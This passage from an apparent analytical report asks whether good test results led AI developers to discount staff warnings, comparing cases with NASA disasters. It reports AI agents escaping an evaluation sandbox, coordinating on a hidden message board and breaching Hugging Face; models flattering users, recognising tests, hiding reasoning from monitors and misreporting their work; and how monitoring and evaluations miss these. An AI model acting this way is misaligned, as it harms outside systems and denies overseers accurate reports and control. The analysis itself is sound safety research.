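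However, the testers' warning was vague, at least in OpenAI's account. Experienced testers may feel that a model is slightly off for many reasons, and some people dislike any change to a familiar product. To judge how seriously to take the feeling, managers would have needed to know how often the testers had been right before. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, which is too few to establish anyone's track record.

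It's also unclear whether anyone repeated the warning. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and Altman had asked colleagues to look into puzzling emails he received in March from people who thought that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. But general discussions and emails about earlier versions don't show that a tester objected to HH, was overruled and objected again. The Slack channel suggests that several people discussed the fault, but not that they took it to the decision-makers more than once.

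Production pressure is especially hard to separate from reassurance here because the same number could have produced both. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of the product's success, and HH did well on daily returns. A manager who took that result as evidence of a good model would have wanted to launch, and so would a manager who only cared about growth. Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report from 10 April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. Those cuts might help explain why the tests had gaps, but they don't explain why OpenAI discounted the testers who noticed something.

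If HH had done badly in the A/B test, OpenAI would probably have chosen another version, so the good result was probably necessary for the launch. The fourth element, however, requires that the testers' doubts counted for less because of the result. OpenAI's account suggests that they did, since it describes weighing the doubts directly against the numbers. But such a vague warning might not have stopped the launch even if the numbers had been mediocre.

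### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left their test environment and entered outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity.

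The dates below come from two documents OpenAI published on 26 August 2026: *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board. On-call staff advise that the run does not have to stop. |
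| 4 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out a shared internal service. |
| 5–6 July | Responders find signs of a serious break-in. They take the service offline, remove exposed credentials, block known weaknesses and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
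| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the incident has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it finds evidence that its own agents were involved. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |

OpenAI wrote that an internal team "observed" the behaviour in late May, but the team may not have warned anyone. The leaders who handled the response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. Either the team raised no alarm, or its alarm did not reach the right people. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy would apply to both possibilities, since information can stay within one team without anyone hiding it.

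The decision on 27 June is harder to explain by missing information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates it to a month after the team's observation. By then, responders to the alert had found the signal in the noise, in Wohlstetter's terms. They knew that agents in the evaluation were using a message board nobody had given them, and that the activity extended to the internal network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue, and OpenAI's report doesn't give their reason.

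They may have expected such an alert. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a security tool that detects hacking during it might seem to confirm that the test works. If earlier alerts had been harmless, staff may have become used to them, much as train drivers can get used to caution signals. Or they may have thought that stopping the run would lose too much time. No public evidence supports any of these explanations, and there is no sign that a passed test or other good news influenced the advice.

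Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because in July the agents got out through a different weakness. The alert's main value was in showing that the agents were sharing what they learned. A team that understood this would have had reason to look for other ways out, not just repair the weaknesses the agents had already used. But eight days later, the leaders of the response still did not appreciate what the June responders had found.

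### The repairs of 5 and 6 July

The repairs come closest to a reassuring result in this case. OpenAI wrote that cybersecurity evaluations resumed "with these mitigations in place", which suggests that staff thought the repairs had made it safe enough to continue. The repairs had some effect, as three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Rebuilding the service also happened to wipe the message board, so one visible sign of the problem disappeared before the leaders had understood the problem.

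Agents used the rebuilt service to reach the internet again less than 47 hours after it came online. Littlewood and Strigini's argument about repaired software applies here, because any earlier period without trouble gave little information about the new version. Even a longer quiet period would have been weak evidence if the evaluations were not running, since the agents taking them tested the defences hardest.

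OpenAI staff did not realise that their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This suggests that they trusted the repairs too much, though poor monitoring would have left them unaware of the breakout even if they had doubted the repairs.

It is still doubtful that the repairs made anyone take a warning less seriously. The leaders who oversaw the response cannot have discounted the May observation if they did not know about it, and on-call staff had set aside the June alert before the repairs began. The closest comparison is the Nimrod, whose safety case apparently discouraged people from looking for a danger that nobody had clearly pointed out. At OpenAI, however, some employees had already seen the danger, so the leaders could have learned of it by asking the right colleagues.

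### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" had contributed to the incident, and it has since tightened its rules on escalation. In the shorter of the two documents it published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have". By writing "should have", OpenAI conceded that staff had made a mistake, which is more than the missed chance it conceded in the technical report.

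OpenAI qualified both statements with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight". This is reasonable for the events of May. Investigators later reviewed millions of records of models at work, using monitoring methods they had improved after learning what to look for. The team that saw one agent using a message board in May did not have this advantage. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for 27 June, when the monitoring tool had raised an alert and responders had connected it to the right evaluation.

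Outside investigators have not checked OpenAI's account of these decisions. The company asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That period began on the day the evaluations resumed, after the observation in May, the advice in June and the repairs. What the public knows about those earlier events therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

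### The employees who wrote to executives

The clearest report of a warning to senior people is *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman in The New York Times. They reported that two employees, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, had emailed top executives months before the incident. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

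OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety and took any concerns seriously, according to DT Next's reprint of the article. He said that employees could report safety issues through internal channels, that OpenAI had slowed some development to strengthen security, and that it recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices. In the comments the newspaper printed, he did not deny that the exchange had happened.

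The warning seems to have been about a real weakness. OpenAI already had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not using them on the evaluations involved in the incident. It later estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The article doesn't specify what kind of monitoring the two employees wanted, so they may have meant something else. Still, they complained about monitoring during tests, which is much more specific than a general worry about safety.

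The reporters saw messages containing the employees' concerns, so the evidence for those concerns does not depend on anyone's memory of events before the attack. But readers do not know the messages' exact dates or wording, or everything the executives wrote back. The employees themselves are the source for the claims that OpenAI introduced no extra measures, that workers had raised concerns for months, and that the company brushed them aside or acted too slowly each time.

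The employees had a good reason to stay anonymous, because they did not have permission to talk to the press. But readers therefore cannot judge whether they were in a position to know what the company did next, or whether they had a grievance against it. Selection is also a problem, since employees whose warnings proved wrong have little reason to call a reporter. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. That does not make the report wrong, but independent confirmation would be valuable.

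### Schedule or reassurance?

If the report is accurate, the executives' answer to the employees was a textbook example of production pressure. They reportedly cited the release date. They are not reported to have said that the models had passed a test, that earlier evaluations had gone smoothly or that the existing monitoring was good enough. Executives who felt reassured would normally have offered the worried employees some good news of this kind.

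Reassurance could still have contributed. Executives may have found it easier to put the schedule first because no earlier evaluation had caused a serious public incident. Barkett and colleagues would expect this, since they think pressure and past success reinforce each other. But the same could be said of almost any organisation before its first serious accident, so the absence of an earlier disaster is not enough evidence for this explanation.

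Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some employees had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Concerns that go back nearly four years are hard to connect to one reassuring test result. Outsiders have also raised concerns. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Stuckey's first reaction looks more like irritation with the researchers than confidence in a test result, although one exchange is weak evidence.

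Reassurance explains the July repairs better than it explains any other part of the story. Staff may have restarted sooner because they wanted to finish the evaluations, but they stopped to make repairs first. This suggests that they cared whether the system was safe, and they seem to have believed that it was.

### Scoring the two cases

| Element | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
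| Latent hazard | Yes: a model trained to please its users | Yes: agents that could leave their test environment, with little monitoring |
| Repeated warnings from frontline staff | Weak: vague and not clearly repeated | Partly: reported emails about monitoring, but no known warning from the team that saw the agents in May |
| Reassuring result | Yes: good evaluations and user tests | Yes, but late: the repairs of 5 and 6 July |
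| Warnings given less weight because of it | Probably | Not shown |
| Harm or proof | Yes | Yes |

The GPT-4o update scores "probably" on the fourth element because OpenAI attributed the launch to good results. In the Hugging Face incident, the release schedule is the only reported reason for setting aside a warning. The repairs came after both that warning and the 27 June alert.

Internal documents could change either score. The most useful would be what the on-call staff wrote on 27 June, which might show whether they were relying on earlier harmless alerts, worrying about delay or just seeing what they expected from a hacking test. The full exchange between the two employees and the executives would show whether anyone mentioned past results as well as the deadline. Some of these documents may become public through legal action. By late August 2026, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed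 OpenAI about the incident, and other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve its internal documents, according to Axios.

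## How far the findings apply to AI safety evaluations

Two cases at one company are too few to show whether AI developers are repeating NASA's mistakes. Two papers from 2026 address the question by comparing AI developers with organisations that researchers understand better. In September, Barkett and colleagues argued that the conditions behind earlier disasters already exist in AI development. In *Deviant Machines*, from November, Frederic Lemieux and Shadi Abouzeid of Georgetown University see a resemblance but do not conclude that those conditions already exist.

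### Four mechanisms from three disasters

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on organisations: production pressure, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the weakening of outside oversight. They look for these mechanisms in the Challenger disaster, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often the mechanisms lead to failure. Their main claim about AI is that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within those processes.

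The evidence for production pressure is the strongest. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, because that was faster and cheaper. To correct the modified aircraft's handling, it added software that relied on a single sensor. AI companies also compete hard. OpenAI executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in 2025 the company updated its safety framework to allow for relaxing its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A cautious company can also lose business without preventing anything. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's Claude after a refusal on safety grounds, and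 that OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks hours later.

But hurry could also explain why AI companies set a warning aside, so stronger evidence that they are in a hurry makes a successful test less necessary as an explanation.

Barkett and colleagues argue that releases without a catastrophe give false assurance, and that each one raises the level of risk people accept in the next generation of models. They cite the Hugging Face incident as proof that the worry is no longer hypothetical, although nobody has shown that reassurance weakened a warning in that case. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is a better example. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and that GPT-6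 Astra never did. According to Rodriguez, the people running the safety tests still told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

No public document shows that the 0 per cent result led OpenAI to give the testers' doubts less weight, although it looks as if a good result outweighed a warning. The testers said that they could not judge the model, which is a weaker claim than saying that it was dangerous. OpenAI also had more than that result to rely on. It described stricter isolation, monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

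Some appeals to a good record are not false assurance. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "our track record validates the overall strategy", as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei was referring to times when Anthropic had given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, not arguing that its next model would be safe because earlier ones had caused no disaster.

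Structural secrecy has weaker support. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults without reporting them, so the people who could have acted never learned of the faults. For AI, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that their companies put products first. But a researcher who resigns over a company's priorities usually thinks its leaders knew about the danger and went ahead. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that concern increased with seniority, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If that is right, the people at the top know about the general worry, though the hierarchy may still keep details from them. The May 2026 observation that never reached the leaders of OpenAI's July response is better evidence of structural secrecy than the resignations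 are.

The comparison between oversight of Boeing and oversight of AI also needs adjusting. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues rightly see the same self-certification in AI, but they call the mechanism "erosion", which implies that strong oversight existed and then weakened. Outside scrutiny of AI started from almost nothing and grew in 2026. Britain's AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff. Neither organisation can order a company to hold back a model,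 so AI companies still largely regulate themselves.

Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning and adapting under difficult conditions, and suggest a way to tell learning from the normalisation of deviance. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new safety information. If they are normalising deviance, the policies should change after competitive events and become more permissive. OpenAI's record is mixed by this standard. The 2025 clause about competitors fits normalisation. The requirements in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which include safety cases and a safety review before a model advances to each new stage, came after the Hugging Face incident and fit learning. The test would be hard to apply to many policies, because a competitor's launch and a safety finding can fall in the same month,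 and a company may sensibly drop a rule after learning that it is useless.

### A resemblance without a history

Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents that developers, governments and researchers disclosed between February and September 2026. They mainly asked which theories of crime and deviance fit AI agents that break rules, but they also examined the organisations that ran the agents. They distinguished three strengths of claim: that the record matches the pattern a theory describes, that the theory explains events at least as well as its rivals, and that evidence favours the theory over those rivals.

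Lemieux and Abouzeid make their weakest claim about research on organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran hacking evaluations without the safeguards used in products, in AISI's case deliberately. OpenAI did not escalate early signals properly and resumed its evaluations after a partial fix. These facts resemble the run-up to earlier accidents. But Lemieux and Abouzeid call normalisation of deviance a hypothesis, because one episode per organisation cannot show that anyone repeatedly accepted a departure from the rules. NASA repeatedly accepted damaged seals after flights and recorded a new reason each time, and no AI company has published a comparable series of decisions.

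They are right about the record they used, but OpenAI's conduct during 2026 may be the start of a series of incidents that can be compared over time. Before the attack on Hugging Face, staff let a run continue after an alert and restarted evaluations soon after repairs, which could have been the start of normalisation. Afterwards OpenAI responded more strictly, pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks and keeping certain larger runs stopped until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got online again and reached an outside chatbot, and the company halted its most advanced training. If OpenAI had been normalising breakouts, this fairly harmless one should have caused less alarm than the earlier ones.

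But the public was watching by then, and NASA was also careful on its first flights after Challenger. Normalisation of deviance grows during long periods without visible harm, so a better test will be how AI companies respond to small breakouts after a quiet year or two.

Lemieux and Abouzeid could include only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, and they had no cases in which the same conditions led to no incident. Only AISI's report gave the number of attempts, with unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The other incidents give no basis for calculating a rate, and neither do accident inquiries.

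### Why a passed AI evaluation is weaker evidence

Unlike a rubber seal, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Rodriguez reports that researchers found GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so good behaviour in the test might not carry over to real use.

By the rule of three, if a model behaves well on 2,000 independent test prompts, the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is about 0.15 per cent. If it recognises half of the prompts as tests and always behaves well on those, only the other 1,000 provide evidence, and the limit rises to 0.3 per cent. That loss is modest, but the model may recognise the prompts that matter most, because an opportunity to do serious harm often looks staged. If 20 of the 2,000 prompts offer such an opportunity and the model recognises 18 of them, testers have only two useful trials of how it behaves when the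 stakes are high, too few to rule out a misbehaviour rate of 75 per cent.

Testers try to detect this problem by reading the model's written reasoning, but they can miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI (2026) revised its report on GPT-6 Astra to emphasise that it measured "metagaming", reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, only when the model wrote it down. A model that stopped writing it down would get a better score even if nothing else changed. According to Rodriguez, Astra wrote much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

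A model can also behave worse because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. *Deviant Machines* describes one of Anthropic's hacking exercises, in which Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Some alarming results may therefore exaggerate how badly a model would act if it knew that its targets were real. Unlike an engineer testing a seal, an evaluator needs to know what the model believed about its situation.

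Developers also change models between tests, and a good score may not hold for the next version. GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's new test, but its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). OpenAI may have found this with a different test, but managers couldn't assume that the earlier result still held. The shuttle also changed between flights, but its engineers could usually list the parts that had changed, whereas further training can alter many of a model's behaviours at once.

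Tests of dangerous abilities have a further weakness, because a model passes by failing to do something. A model that breaks into a practice network has the ability, but one that fails may lack it or may have needed better tools, more time or help. ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that OpenAI's agents were taking in July 2026, had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those failures may not have shown the limit of the models' skill. *Deviant Machines* reports that OpenAI attributes the scale of the Hugging Face attack to work that agents pooled across runs. A test of one agent working alone doesn't measure what hundreds of agents can do when they share notes.

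Trying to correct a bad result can also spoil the next test. One experiment cited in *Deviant Machines* found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning may teach it to hide the reasoning rather than change its behaviour. Anthropic also found that letting training rewards depend on the written reasoning had "substantially damaged" people's ability to monitor one line of models. Developers can therefore hide a fault from the next test by accident, unlike a shuttle engineer who paints over a crack before an inspection.

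### What is easier to check in AI

AI evaluators can repeat an incident under different conditions, whereas NASA couldn't relaunch Challenger on a warmer morning to see whether the joint held. Anthropic repeated the circumstances of its hacking incidents with other models and found that newer ones acted harmfully in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. When researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised, another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked significantly less often. Such tests cost far less than a rocket launch and can separate causes that an accident inquiry could only argue about.

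Computers also record nearly everything an agent does, so investigators can go back to old evidence with new questions. In July 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, after further study of the same incidents, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. Nobody disputed what the models had done, but the new conclusion undermined the earlier, more reassuring interpretation.

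Later searches have also found incidents that earlier ones missed. Anthropic's first scan of its records found three of the four incidents it eventually disclosed. OpenAI found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access when it looked back in September, according to DT Next. Transluce, an independent laboratory, used records from a public website to find signs of unauthorised agent activity from March 2026, two months before the earliest incident developers had disclosed.

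A clean search therefore needs the same caution as any other reassuring result. Suppose that a search misses a quarter of incidents, as Anthropic's first scan did, and that an investigator initially puts the chance of an incident at 50 per cent. After a clean search, the chance is still 20 per cent. The miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only four incidents, and there may be a fifth that nobody has found.

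The records also help only if somebody reads them. OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on frontier training, which it considered the highest-risk work, but the Hugging Face attack came from an evaluation. In another case, a monitor that covered 20 per cent of training samples took six weeks to catch a model writing itself instructions to conceal mistakes. OpenAI has said that reviewing its petabytes of logs will take months.

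These logs make it easier to establish that a hazard was real, but they are much less useful for establishing the fourth element of the pattern, because they record what an agent did and not why a manager let the run continue. To learn the manager's reasons, investigators need emails and meeting notes, as they did at NASA, and the company controls access to them.

### Staff judgment as formal evidence

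AI companies sometimes ask employees for their views before releasing a model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports published with its models, use staff surveys as part of the evidence about what a model can do. People who have worked with a model for weeks may notice abilities and faults that no prepared test covers, as OpenAI's testers did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A survey also records their views before the outcome is known.

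However, a survey of frontline staff can produce reassurance as well as warnings. If most of them say that a model has not reached a dangerous level of ability, the company can cite their answers as a reason to go ahead. Those answers may be biased, because the employees know the release schedule, work with the people who built the model and may own shares in the company. They also talk to each other, so 20 similar answers may represent far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

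Averaging staff answers can also hide a warning. If a dangerous ability shows up only in work that 5 per cent of employees do, a random survey of 20 employees has a 36 per cent chance of including none of them. If it includes one, 19 answers may be reassuring and one alarming. A summary could report this as 95 per cent agreement that the model is safe, even though the alarming answer would be the most valuable in the survey.

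A company can reasonably go back to an employee who reports an alarming ability and check that they understood the question. But if it checks only the alarming answers, any corrections will make the model look safer. Checking a random selection of reassuring answers as well, or having outsiders ask the questions, would be fairer.

### Decisions that changed

Some AI companies have slowed down or held back a model because of safety concerns. The four best-known decisions to do so differ in what prompted them and in how much good news the managers had to set aside.

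| Decision | What prompted it | Good news that pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Safety staff feared that it could help people make biological weapons | None reported |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training (September 2026) | An agent got online | New safeguards added after July |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | Researchers' concerns and worse test results on alignment | Better results on complex tasks |
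| Anthropic delays its next large training run (announced November 2026) | No specific incident, according to Amodei | An August report that found no pause necessary |

The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the clearest case of a staff warning changing a decision. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that safety staff warned Amodei shortly before the launch. Competitors were about to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at over $61 billion, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less powerful than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

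Accident inquiries never cover a case like this, because the warning was apparently wrong and nothing went badly. The tests addressed the danger the staff had described, so the result was a good reason to discount the warning. The story reflects well on Anthropic, and Amodei is one of its sources, but it shows that managers under pressure can take a warning seriously with only a short delay.

For GPT-6.1 Astra, the test results were consistent with the staff's judgment. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. It did better than earlier models on complex tasks but worse on tests of whether it did what users intended, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. It was more deceptive about what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release the day before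 its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. This is good evidence that a bad test result can outweigh commercial pressure, but little evidence of whether OpenAI would have listened to the same researchers if the model had passed.

OpenAI's training pause followed an incident rather than a warning. Employees had complained about monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack, but their complaints had no reported effect. Sam Altman said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A source told Axios that the incident had begun a broader change in how AI companies thought about scaling safely. By September, OpenAI was willing to stop training over a breakout that did far less damage than the attack.

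OpenAI then set AI agents to attack the training systems it had kept connected to the internet for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

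Anthropic's delay is the hardest to interpret. In August, the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had put off the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay. The favourable report evidently didn't prevent the delay, but nobody has shown that staff concerns led to it.

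Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date. It also notes that the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. False statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real, but Anthropic decides when it ends. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that such slowdowns were "ad hoc decisions" and that the industry needed predictable ones that others could verify.

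None of the four cases clearly shows managers acting on a staff warning that contradicted a good safety result. The GPT-6 Astra case came closer to that kind of conflict, and OpenAI released the model.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Its report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

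They mainly worried that rewarding a model for passing tests during training can teach it to game them, and that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. If these worries are justified, some models will produce reassuring evaluation results because training has made them good at doing so.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even at a cost. Neither company disputed in its reply that employees were worried. Some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety, and IBTimes UK notes that the report included no response from executives to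 this concern.

Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these doubts are at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But some staff have given their names. Several OpenAI researchers signed a public petition called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios, and Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by Fortune, that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pace. With staff disagreeing this openly, their silence is less likely to explain any future failure than it was in many older cases.

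The Axios report does not yet describe an instance of the pattern, because the companies had not released the models and the sources did not describe a good test result that had made executives stop listening. The report is useful because it records the warnings before anyone knows the outcome, but the warnings are rather general. "The model may deceive its monitors" could seem prophetic after almost any serious AI accident, much as the Texas City forecast of a death did. An internal memo that named a model, a test and how the model would defeat the test would be far stronger evidence, whether or not the prediction came true.

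## Measures meant to give warnings weight

A warning can fail because staff keep quiet, managers soften the message, or the decision-maker hears it and goes ahead anyway. Each remedy mostly addresses one of these three failures. A rule that lets more correct warnings through usually lets more mistaken ones through as well. The table lists the measures roughly from best tested to least tested.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
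|---|---|---|
| Messages from leaders that stress safety | People don't recognise a near miss, so nobody warns | More harmless events to examine |
| Engineers who are independent of the project | Decision-makers overrule a warning | Slower approvals |
| Formal dissent | Managers soften a warning | Senior managers' time, and sometimes a delay |
| Confidential reporting | Nobody warns, for fear of punishment | Many reports of minor errors |
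| A duty to pause after an alert | Decision-makers set a warning aside | Needless pauses |
| Safety cases | Decision-makers rely on a weak test result | Paperwork, which can itself reassure people |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers | Nobody warns, for fear of dismissal | Time spent on mistaken complaints |

### Messages about near misses

People tend to rate a manager who got lucky about as highly as one whose mission simply went well. In *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects*, Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers (2014) tested whether an organisation's messages could correct this, in three studies with MBA students and NASA managers and contractors. Subtle prompts that encouraged accountability, risk aversion and a sense of the project's significance led both groups to examine near misses more critically.

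Encouragingly, the prompts worked on NASA staff, whose habits might have been hard to change. But psychologists have struggled to replicate many effects of subtle prompts, and a prompt to avoid risk might just make managers judge everything more harshly, including successes, without helping them tell which warnings deserve attention.

Dillon and colleagues studied part of this problem in *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* (2016), using laboratory experiments and a database of anomaly reports from NASA's uncrewed missions. The reports covered 1989 to 2010, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). NASA staff reported near misses at a higher rate when the agency's leaders put more emphasis on safety relative to goals such as efficiency (a stronger "safety climate"), and when the project's stakes were higher. In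 the experiments, both factors made participants more likely to distinguish near misses from successes, so they weren't just judging every outcome more harshly.

The NASA records are harder to interpret because leaders talk more about safety after an accident, when engineers are also most afraid of another one. Fear alone might have raised the reporting rate. The experiments avoid this problem, but they measured whether people recognised a near miss, not whether a manager then acted on a colleague's warning.

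Messages take little effort, and managers could also change how they describe a near miss, since Tinsley and colleagues found that people took more precautions when one was presented as a disaster that almost happened. However, Peter Madsen, who worked on the NASA study, told BYU News that leaders have to back up their talk about safety because employees are good at noticing what managers really value. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026, made a similar point about AI companies, arguing that people need to look deeper than "specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, as quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. The NASA study gives his argument some support, though nobody has run a similar study on an AI company.

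### Independent engineers and formal dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA put engineers with no responsibility for schedule or cost in control of technical requirements and all exceptions to them. NASA set up such a technical authority and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical staff who are not funded by the projects they check. Under NASA's formal dissent process, anyone who disagrees with a decision can also ask for a written record of the disagreement and a ruling from higher management, up to the head of the agency if necessary.

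A formal dissent process is meant to send objections up the management chain in writing, so that managers don't soften them along the way. It would have given Rodney Rocha somewhere to send his angry email about Columbia, but sending it would still have taken courage.

A dispute over foam tested the new arrangements in 2006. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some of the foam on its tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that a delay would only create more schedule pressure later. Discovery came back safely, but one safe flight is almost no evidence about who was right. The warning had reached Griffin intact and he had to give his reasons, but it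 did not stop the launch.

NASA made the opposite choice on 24 August 2024, when it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule back from the space station without its crew. Starliner had taken Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams there in June for a stay of about eight days. Helium leaked from its propulsion system, and five of its 28 manoeuvring thrusters failed as it approached the station. Four recovered, and nearly all the thrusters worked well in a test firing in July. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the crew home. But ground tests had shown that heat made a seal in a similar thruster swell, and NASA could not predict how the thrusters would behave during the return.

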